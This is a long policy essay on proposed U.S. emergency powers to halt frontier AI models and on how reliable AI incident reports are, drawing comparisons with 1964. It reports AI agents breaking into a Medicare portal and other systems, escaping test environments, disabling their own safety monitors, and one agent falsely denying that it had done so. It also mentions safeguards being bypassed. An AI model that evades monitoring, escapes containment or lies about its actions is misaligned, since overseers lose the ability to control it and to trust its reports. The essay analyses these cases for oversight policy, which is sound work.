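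Outsiders know about the documents from budget papers, memoranda and other records that discuss them. Early versions would have let the president detain "dangerous persons," censor the news, and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Others provided for forms of martial law or for searches under a general warrant. These records describe documents from past decades, and the current documents may be quite different.

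The best recent evidence concerns a review that George W. Bush's staff conducted from 2004 to 2008. His presidential library released more than 500 pages about it and withheld another 6,000. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) infers from the released pages that at least one emergency document would have used a wartime law on "wire communication," which lets a president close or take over communications facilities. Bush's staff seem to have added three more documents on the same subject. The center warns that a president might apply that law to the internet. Other released pages refer to restrictions on passports and to powers that depend on a declared national emergency.

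In June 2008 Justice Department lawyers were still revising one document "in light of recent Supreme Court opinion." This was almost certainly *Boumediene v. Bush*, which had just given prisoners at Guantánamo Bay the right to challenge their detention in court. One advantage of preparing orders early is that lawyers have time to correct a draft that they might let through in a crisis. But the revised document is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers brought it into line with the ruling or looked for a way around it.

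The released pages contain no sign that Bush's staff consulted Congress. The Fulcrum points out that even the most sensitive covert operations must be reported to eight congressional leaders, but no law requires the president to show anyone in Congress these documents. The president therefore has more control over them than the Johnson administration had over its May draft, which had no force until Congress had read it and voted for it.

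Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has proposed that presidents disclose the documents to the relevant congressional committees. The House passed a version in December 2021 as part of the Protecting Our Democracy Act, but the Senate did not. The provision returned to the Senate in September 2025 in *S. 2838* (2025). A separate House bill, described in Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025), would require Congress to approve national emergencies and would end them after five years. That would limit some of the powers the documents draw on, even if the documents stayed secret.

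Some of these orders presumably show how the government would operate after an attack, which is a real reason to keep them secret. Disclosing them only to a few committees with security clearance would largely meet that concern. The committees could not rewrite a president's order, but they could amend the laws behind it, including the one on wire communication, before anyone had a reason to sign the order.

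## Proposed emergency powers over AI and who holds the drafts

Since the summer of 2026, members of Congress have been drafting bills to stop dangerous AI models, doing much of the work in public. None had become law by 4 December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three they took most seriously in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

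Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the oldest of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on 23 July with four cosponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and one of its three House sponsors is a Republican. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

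The table also includes the AI Kill Switch Act because it deals only with emergencies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the original FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A dangerous model; the July text defines "imminent catastrophic risk" | None; an advanced model needs approval before release | Unacceptable danger for blocking a release; "serious and immediate danger" for an emergency order | Certain emergencies, including loss of control of a model |
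| Who decides | Commerce Department, relying on independent assessors | Commerce Department, relying on independent assessors | Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside the companies | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| What the government may order | Blocking a model | Withholding approval | Blocking a release, halting a model, limits on the growth of capabilities, minimum human oversight | Shutting down or limiting a model |
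| Time limit on an order | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Review or appeal | No special route reported | No special route reported | Sponsors promise "due process" | No special route reported |

A company could normally challenge such an order in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency decisions, unless the final text ruled that out. But a case might take months, and the model would stay off unless a judge suspended the order. If the order had no end date, the company would have to get it lifted, much as the 1964 resolution left it to Congress to end the president's authority.

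### What would set the powers off

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do one of several things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A catastrophic risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending."

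All of this could happen before anything has gone wrong. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes a power in the July version to suspend a model's development or deployment. The threshold is presumably "imminent catastrophic risk." If so, the government would be acting on a forecast, and a company that disagreed would have to argue about probabilities.

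The same bill separately defines a "critical safety incident," which does depend on an event: the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The bill defines 22 terms, but loss of control is not one of them, and it has no minimum level of harm. An official could read it to cover a model that briefly reached a server it was not supposed to.

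The Kill Switch Act leaves even more undecided. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The department would also issue the shutdown orders. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) mentions a duty to consult two other officials, which does not by itself require their agreement. A company that ignored an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

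MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whether or not an incident had occurred, so it does not need to define an emergency. A mistaken report could still influence a licensing decision, but the power to make that decision would not depend on the report. The drawback is that licensing affects every advanced model, including harmless ones, and such a bill is harder to pass than one aimed at rogue systems.

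SAFE would combine the two approaches, but on different schedules. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the bill became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. If the embedded evaluators and safety standards are among the delayed measures, the secretary could spend those 18 months deciding on emergencies with few independent sources of evidence about the models, a difficulty familiar from August 1964.

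The bill's longer-term powers go well beyond emergencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into development, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that together these powers would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. The case for such limits depends on where the technology is heading, so an incident at one company would be weak evidence for or against them.

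### Powers already in law

The government has already stopped the release of a frontier model without any of these bills. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

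Roll Call does not name the law the department used. Export controls usually rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government restrict exports for national security or foreign policy reasons. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The act requires no declared emergency or finding about a particular event, and it exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary court review described above. Export controls are probably the government's fastest tool, but a crude one, since in June they cut off American users whom the order did not mention.

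The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is more demanding. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence service would fit the description of the threat well. An American company's model that broke out of its test environment would not, unless the president could point to a foreign element. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed some for decades. Congress can end one by joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress originally allowed termination by concurrent resolution but changed this after the *Chadha* ruling of 1983.

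The Defense Production Act of 1950 was written to make companies produce things and is less suited to making them stop. It lets the president put government orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense, a term that now includes protecting critical infrastructure. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must make two findings about supply: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. An administration might try to use the act to direct computing power away from a developer, but this would stretch the act's purpose.

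The Defense Production Act is more obviously useful for getting information. In October 2023 President Joe Biden relied on it in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. He cited no AI incident, and the act did not require one. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Finally, the law on "wire communication" that interested George W. Bush's staff applies once the president proclaims a war or a threat of war. A president who blamed an AI cyberattack on a foreign state could issue such a proclamation, though applying the law to data centers would be legally risky.

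None of these four laws requires the government to prove that a particular incident occurred. Two of them require the president to make a formal declaration, but he judges the threat himself. Courts have generally been reluctant to second-guess presidents about whether an emergency exists. An official acting under existing law could therefore be wrong about an AI incident and still have the legal power to respond to it, as Johnson did after 4 August 1964.

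### Drafts that outsiders could read

The FRONTIER Act is the closest AI counterpart to the May draft, because most of its substance existed before the incident that drew attention to it. In early June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In mid-July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About a week later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of their draft on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The whole process took seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

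Those weeks gave critics time to work on a 269-page text. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws. The July bill was narrower. According to Policy Gradients, it still took precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. By December none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

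The text changed in the direction the critics wanted, and people who had never held office could take part in the argument. Public criticism was surely not the only cause of the change, since the summer's incidents also made weakening state protections harder to defend.

Publishing a draft also lets any lawyer who reads it report ordinary mistakes. The July FRONTIER text numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but later clauses refer to them by letter, so the reference for the computing threshold points to a subsection (l) that does not exist.

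Unlike the Tonkin resolution, the FRONTIER Act was open to changes after the incident. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add requirements for keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted a markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill, in September. He was responding to one event, but he proposed the change openly, and it concerned the problem the event had exposed.

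The sponsors of SAFE asked for comments even earlier in the process. On 19 November they published an outline before finishing the legislative text, and Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the emergency authority "targeted." Anyone who doubts that still has time to propose a narrower trigger or an end date.

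Groups outside government can also publish drafts in advance. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, released a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips to verify compliance. Governments have not adopted it, and it would go much further than any of the American bills. If a crisis made governments want such a treaty quickly, critics would already have had a chance to find this draft's weak points.

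### Drafts that outsiders could not read

The best-documented unpublished executive text on AI is a framework for testing models before their release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Compliance was voluntary, and the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalized the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

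The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and listed basic points that were unclear, including which models the framework covered and who could see it. Hashim and colleagues likewise think MONITOR would in effect make the administration's current approach official. Developers have good reason to comply with a voluntary request from a government that imposed export controls on a company's models the same month. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

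This framework differs from the May draft because officials were apparently already using it in the autumn, not holding it for an incident. But it raises the same problem of who holds the text, because neither Congress nor the public could properly judge a licensing system whose rules they had not seen. The executive may also have drafts meant for an AI emergency. The Presidential Emergency Action Documents are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them deals with AI.

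Congress also keeps some drafts private. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, describes a bill that senators were negotiating in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Legislators often need some privacy to reach a compromise, but a bill negotiated this way could reach the floor during a crisis, when others would have little time to read it.

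Companies can also keep drafts ready. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Many AI safety advocates also criticized it. Giving legislators draft language is a normal part of lobbying, and a company cannot enact its text. But the critics could respond to the wording only because someone leaked it. If the draft had stayed private, a legislator in a hurry after an incident could have introduced it as his own.

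### The case for writing the power in advance

Supporters of a shutdown power argue that the government should not have to improvise. When Lieu introduced his bill, he said it would give the government "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The June export controls support the argument for a dedicated law. Officials used a tool designed for foreign trade, and it affected every user of the two models, whereas a dedicated law could have restricted only the dangerous capability.

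Advance drafting also gives legislators time to decide on limits calmly. They can debate how long an order should last, who must agree to it and what a company may appeal. These questions are technical and rather dull, so members are unlikely to spend long on them in the week after a disaster. The four bills have been public for only a few days to a few months, and time limits and appeals have already emerged as needing more work.

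The argument against is that an incident can lead Congress to approve a broad power along with a narrow one, as it did in 1964. The SAFE AI Act contains a power to halt a dangerous model and a power to limit how fast the whole industry advances. Both may be justified, but members who voted for the bill the week after a model escaped would mostly be thinking about the escape. A company's lawyers could later complain, as Clifford Case did about Tonkin, that Congress had never intended the wider use.

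Some campaigners openly connect the incidents with lasting powers. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts "demand a strong response." They asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluations. Three days earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff cited researchers losing control of AI agents and called for independent monitors inside the companies. There is nothing improper about this, because a series of incidents is better evidence than a single one, and the groups named the measures they wanted, so senators could weigh each on its merits.

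The incidents have not yet led to votes like those of August 1964. Committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That same week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Members disagreed about state laws and had several bills to choose from.

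An incident that killed many people could change this quickly. The president might then ignore the published bills and send Congress a text that officials had prepared in private. Members could at least compare it with several recent bills on the same subject, including any limits on emergency orders their sponsors had added by then.

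## AI incident reports and the risk of acting on a wrong account

Members of Congress voting after an AI disaster would have to rely on someone else's account of it. In 2026, accounts of AI incidents usually came from the company that had built the model, sometimes months late. In other cases, a dramatic first account spread quickly, and people who knew the evidence then disputed it.

### The Medicare breach

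Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

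OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating to give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Accuracy is a respectable reason for delay, but for those four weeks the agency did not know about the vulnerability in its portal.

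The agency was slow too. Its staff opened the email about a day and a half after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny, citing dates from the Guardian, reports that the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered supporting evidence. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government told the public on 24 September. Before then, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first.

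OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file, and that the company had found "no evidence" of access to patients' records. Services Australia could confirm the weakness by testing its own system, but establishing everything the agent had read was much harder without OpenAI's records. The email dealt with the Medicare portal, but Bot Mutiny counts four government systems that the model reached, so a minister who had seen only the email would have underestimated the episode.

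### The agent that denied it

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring during coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the first to 3 October, when an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts, and the second to 6 October, when an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor. The second agent then told the human programmer that it had not done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) led with this denial.

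OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why this had happened. The first agent had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app and may have applied them too broadly. The agents may also have had some tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI said it had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. It did not count the two incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

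The false denial makes AI incidents harder to investigate, because asking the agent is the quickest way to find out what it did. On 4 August 1964 Washington questioned Captain Herrick, who volunteered his doubts within hours. An investigator can't count on a model to do the same. Someone who had only the agent's conversation with the programmer would have concluded that the monitor was still running. OpenAI presumably had other records that contradicted the agent, but an agent that removes its monitor may also leave investigators without a record of what it does next.

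Politicians could use these incidents to support very different laws. One politician could describe them as agents shutting off their own oversight, and another as software following a badly worded instruction. Both descriptions fit the facts that OpenAI published.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a program in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for flaws and report them (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through software from other suppliers and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

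Anthropic acknowledged the intrusion and said the agents had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but had not touched source code, model weights or customers' conversations. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that some customers' contact and account details were exposed.

In its draft report, Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for every American company. *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products. If so, the figure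 of "under 12 hours" covers only the successful attempt.

Both companies had something to gain. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral was only months old, but investors valued it at $1.4 billion and at least three federal agencies were paying for its services. Cathedral sells protection against AI attacks, so a frightening result is good advertising for it. Anthropic sells its models to businesses that want to know their data is safe. An unnamed Trump administration official reasoned that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That may be true, but the worry is about spies stealing models, and Anthropic says Cathedral's agents never reached a model.

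The Washington Post asked an outside expert, Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review the draft report. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). His opinion supports Cathedral's claim about the flaw but does not settle the argument about national security. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the suppliers, so other experts cannot examine the weaknesses.

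### An order based on a disputed finding

By then the government had already acted once on a contested report. Its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from 12 June to 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Amazon's findings had alarmed the administration, but people familiar with them told Axios that the findings concerned Fable's ability to write "proofs of concept," which demonstrate that a security flaw is real (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams often use these to understand and fix flaws.

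Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, saw a copy of the findings. On 15 June, three days after the order, she wrote that they involved prompts for defensive work and no mass exploitation of the model. She may not have been neutral, because she fits the description of an expert Anthropic had brought in, who had helped the Defense Department set up its program for rewarding people who report flaws. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter that Stamos organized, asking the administration to reverse its decision.

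Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the withdrawal of the export restrictions after a review with Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to the risks "now presented" by the models. It is unclear from this wording whether the department had misjudged the danger or Anthropic had reduced it.

The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. On 23 June an official gave the Associated Press a milder account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a test that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies,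 but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

The public accounts don't connect Warner's remark with the order. But the public waited 12 days for the milder version, which came from an anonymous official, and the NSA declined to comment. The Next Web (2026) fairly described the test as an unsettling demonstration of speed, not evidence of a breach. A senator who had heard only Warner could easily have voted as if foreign spies could already do the same.

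### The evidence compared with 1964

| | Second incident, 1964 | Medicare breach | Weakened monitoring | Cathedral and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the raw records | The Navy and the NSA | OpenAI, with Services Australia holding its own system's records | OpenAI | Both companies, and probably the software suppliers |
| Whether the reporter has a stake | The administration wanted a reprisal and a vote | OpenAI was reporting on its own agent | OpenAI was reporting on its own agents | Cathedral sells security, and Anthropic has customers to reassure |
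| How long correction takes | Doubts within hours; the key intercepts public after 41 years | 83 days until OpenAI told the agency, and 5 more to confirm the weakness | Two weeks from the false denial to disclosure; cause unknown | Anthropic replied at once; still unsettled |
| Whether outsiders can check | Not before the vote | Partly, by testing the portal | Not without OpenAI's records | One expert reviewed the draft report |

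Corrections came much faster in 2026 than after 1964, but mostly because the companies chose to publish. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, since the people who know most about a model usually work for its developer, a rival or a firm selling protection from it. The Johnson administration's stake in the second incident did more damage because Congress could not see the intercepts, including the many that the NSA left out of its summaries.

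Computer records are better evidence than sonar in one important respect. Investigators can copy a log exactly and examine it repeatedly, whereas the noises that the Maddox's sonarman heard were gone by morning. But the developer may be the only one who has the log, or may not keep one. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service for businesses that Anthropic introduced in September, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with "zero data retention." Companies with confidential data have good reasons to want this, but after an incident, investigators might have the monitor's alert and little of the conversation that set it off.

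The danger in 1964 was a false alarm, but an AI incident can just as easily stay hidden. In July Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, and that none had noticed. *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) links the discovery to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which had prompted Anthropic to check its own models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test transcripts, according to The Deep View. If it had not looked, or had kept the result to itself, probably nobody outside would know. Lawmakers who want to prevent false alarms must therefore avoid discouraging companies from looking for real incidents.

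### Duties to report

California and the European Union already require some AI incident reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

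The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." Its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers that follow the code then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep their records for at least five years.

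A 15-day limit like California's would have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it did. The limit runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have helped with the 54 days before that. The California law would probably not have applied anyway. It counts loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In October, OpenAI would have had to make that judgment about its own agents. Neither law requires the developer to tell the government whose computers its model entered, which is what Australia needed.

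The European system of staged reports works better than a single deadline when the facts are uncertain. A developer can report what it knows within five days and correct it a month later in a follow-up report that officials expect, whereas Herrick had no such way to get his doubts to Congress.

Reporting duties also have drawbacks. Short deadlines lead to mistaken first reports, and regulators who receive many reports may overlook the serious ones, as Services Australia's staff overlooked an email for a day and a half. If the deadline runs from the discovery of an incident and late reports bring penalties, companies also have less reason to review old transcripts. A legislature could reduce that problem by requiring regular reviews and treating incidents found in them more leniently.

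### Investigators and raw records

Air crash investigation in the United States offers a model for independent inquiry. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, but another agency regulates the airlines, so the board has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend. It takes charge of the flight recorders and usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, but its finding on the cause often takes more than a year.

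A similar board for AI could have told Congress in June what Amazon's researchers had and had not shown. It would struggle to hire staff, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or advise those companies, as Moussouris may have done. A year is also a long time when developers replace their models every few months. But a preliminary statement of facts would be useful even if the board never explained the cause, and lawmakers would often need the facts more than the explanation. The evaluators the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could do some of this work if they reported to someone other than the official who issued the emergency order.

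Investigators of any kind need the raw records. Developers will object that logs contain customers' private information, trade secrets and sometimes working methods of attack. These are serious objections to publishing the logs, but weaker ones to preserving them. On the day of an incident, a developer could give the regulator a hash of the log, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would not reveal the log's contents, but investigators could later use it to check that they had the original. It would not prove that the log was complete when the developer computed the hash, so investigators would still want to compare the log with records from the victim's computers.

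Storage and secure access cost money, and keeping more data creates another target for thieves. A law could require developers to keep data only for a period around a reported incident. That would be cheaper than keeping everything, but it fails if the developer deletes the data before anyone notices the incident.

### Orders that end unless someone confirms the facts

After the June order, Anthropic called for a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process for blocking unsafe models, "grounded in technical facts," as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in proposing this, but the proposal is sensible. It would be hard to apply, though, because the fewest technical facts are available when the government most wants to act.

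A short first order would reduce the harm from a mistake. A federal judge who issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side can normally keep it in force for 14 days and extend it once for the same period. An AI law could let an official halt a model for two weeks on a plausible report, and require a written finding of confirmed facts before any renewal.

Two weeks would have been enough in some of the 2026 cases. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal five days after the email, and Moussouris published her assessment of Amazon's findings within three days of the order. But two weeks was not long enough for OpenAI to explain why its agents had weakened their monitoring. A renewal should therefore depend on what the model did and whether it could do it again, without requiring anyone to establish why, because otherwise an order on a dangerous model could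 lapse just because nobody understood the model.

This remedy has weak points too. A company could withhold its logs until the order expired, so the law would have to pause the time limit while the company refused access. Officials could also renew orders out of habit, as presidents have done with national emergencies. A judge or an independent board would be a better check on renewals than the official who issued the first order.

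A stronger rule would end an order automatically if the account it was based on turned out to be false. By contrast, the powers granted by the Tonkin resolution did not depend on the attacks and lasted until a majority in Congress voted for repeal.

But someone would still have to decide that the account was false, and Johnson is unlikely to have decided that about the second incident. The rule would need a reviewer outside the executive department that issued the order, with access to the records and a deadline for reporting.

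An account can also be partly wrong. The North Vietnamese did attack the Maddox on 2 August, and Cathedral's agents did enter Anthropic's systems, even if Cathedral exaggerated what that meant. The government should be able to issue a new order on better evidence, as long as it discloses that evidence. Officials would also learn to describe incidents vaguely, since a vague account is hard to disprove. A law could address this by requiring the order to identify the model, the date and the harm.

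### When waiting is too slow

The main objection is that an AI emergency may not leave time for checking. Cathedral's agents got in within 12 hours, while Services Australia took five days to confirm a weakness in its own portal. If a thief copies a model's weights, no later order can undo the theft. An official who waited for a board's preliminary report could easily act too late to prevent the damage.

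That is a good argument for letting officials act on incomplete evidence, as a short first order does, but it gives little support for granting them lasting powers on the same evidence. Johnson did not need a resolution to defend the destroyers on 4 August 1964, and Congress could have waited for the search Herrick suggested without putting any ship at greater risk. Likewise, a government that can halt a model immediately does not need Congress to set rules for the whole industry within days.

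The evidence needed for a first order should also depend on how easily the government can undo it. Nobody could reverse the air strikes of 5 August, but Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on. Even so, security experts warned that the June order took useful tools away from the people defending American networks while foreign attackers kept theirs. As hospitals, banks and government agencies come to depend on a few models, a mistaken two-week halt will do more damage, so officials will need better evidence even for an order they can reverse.
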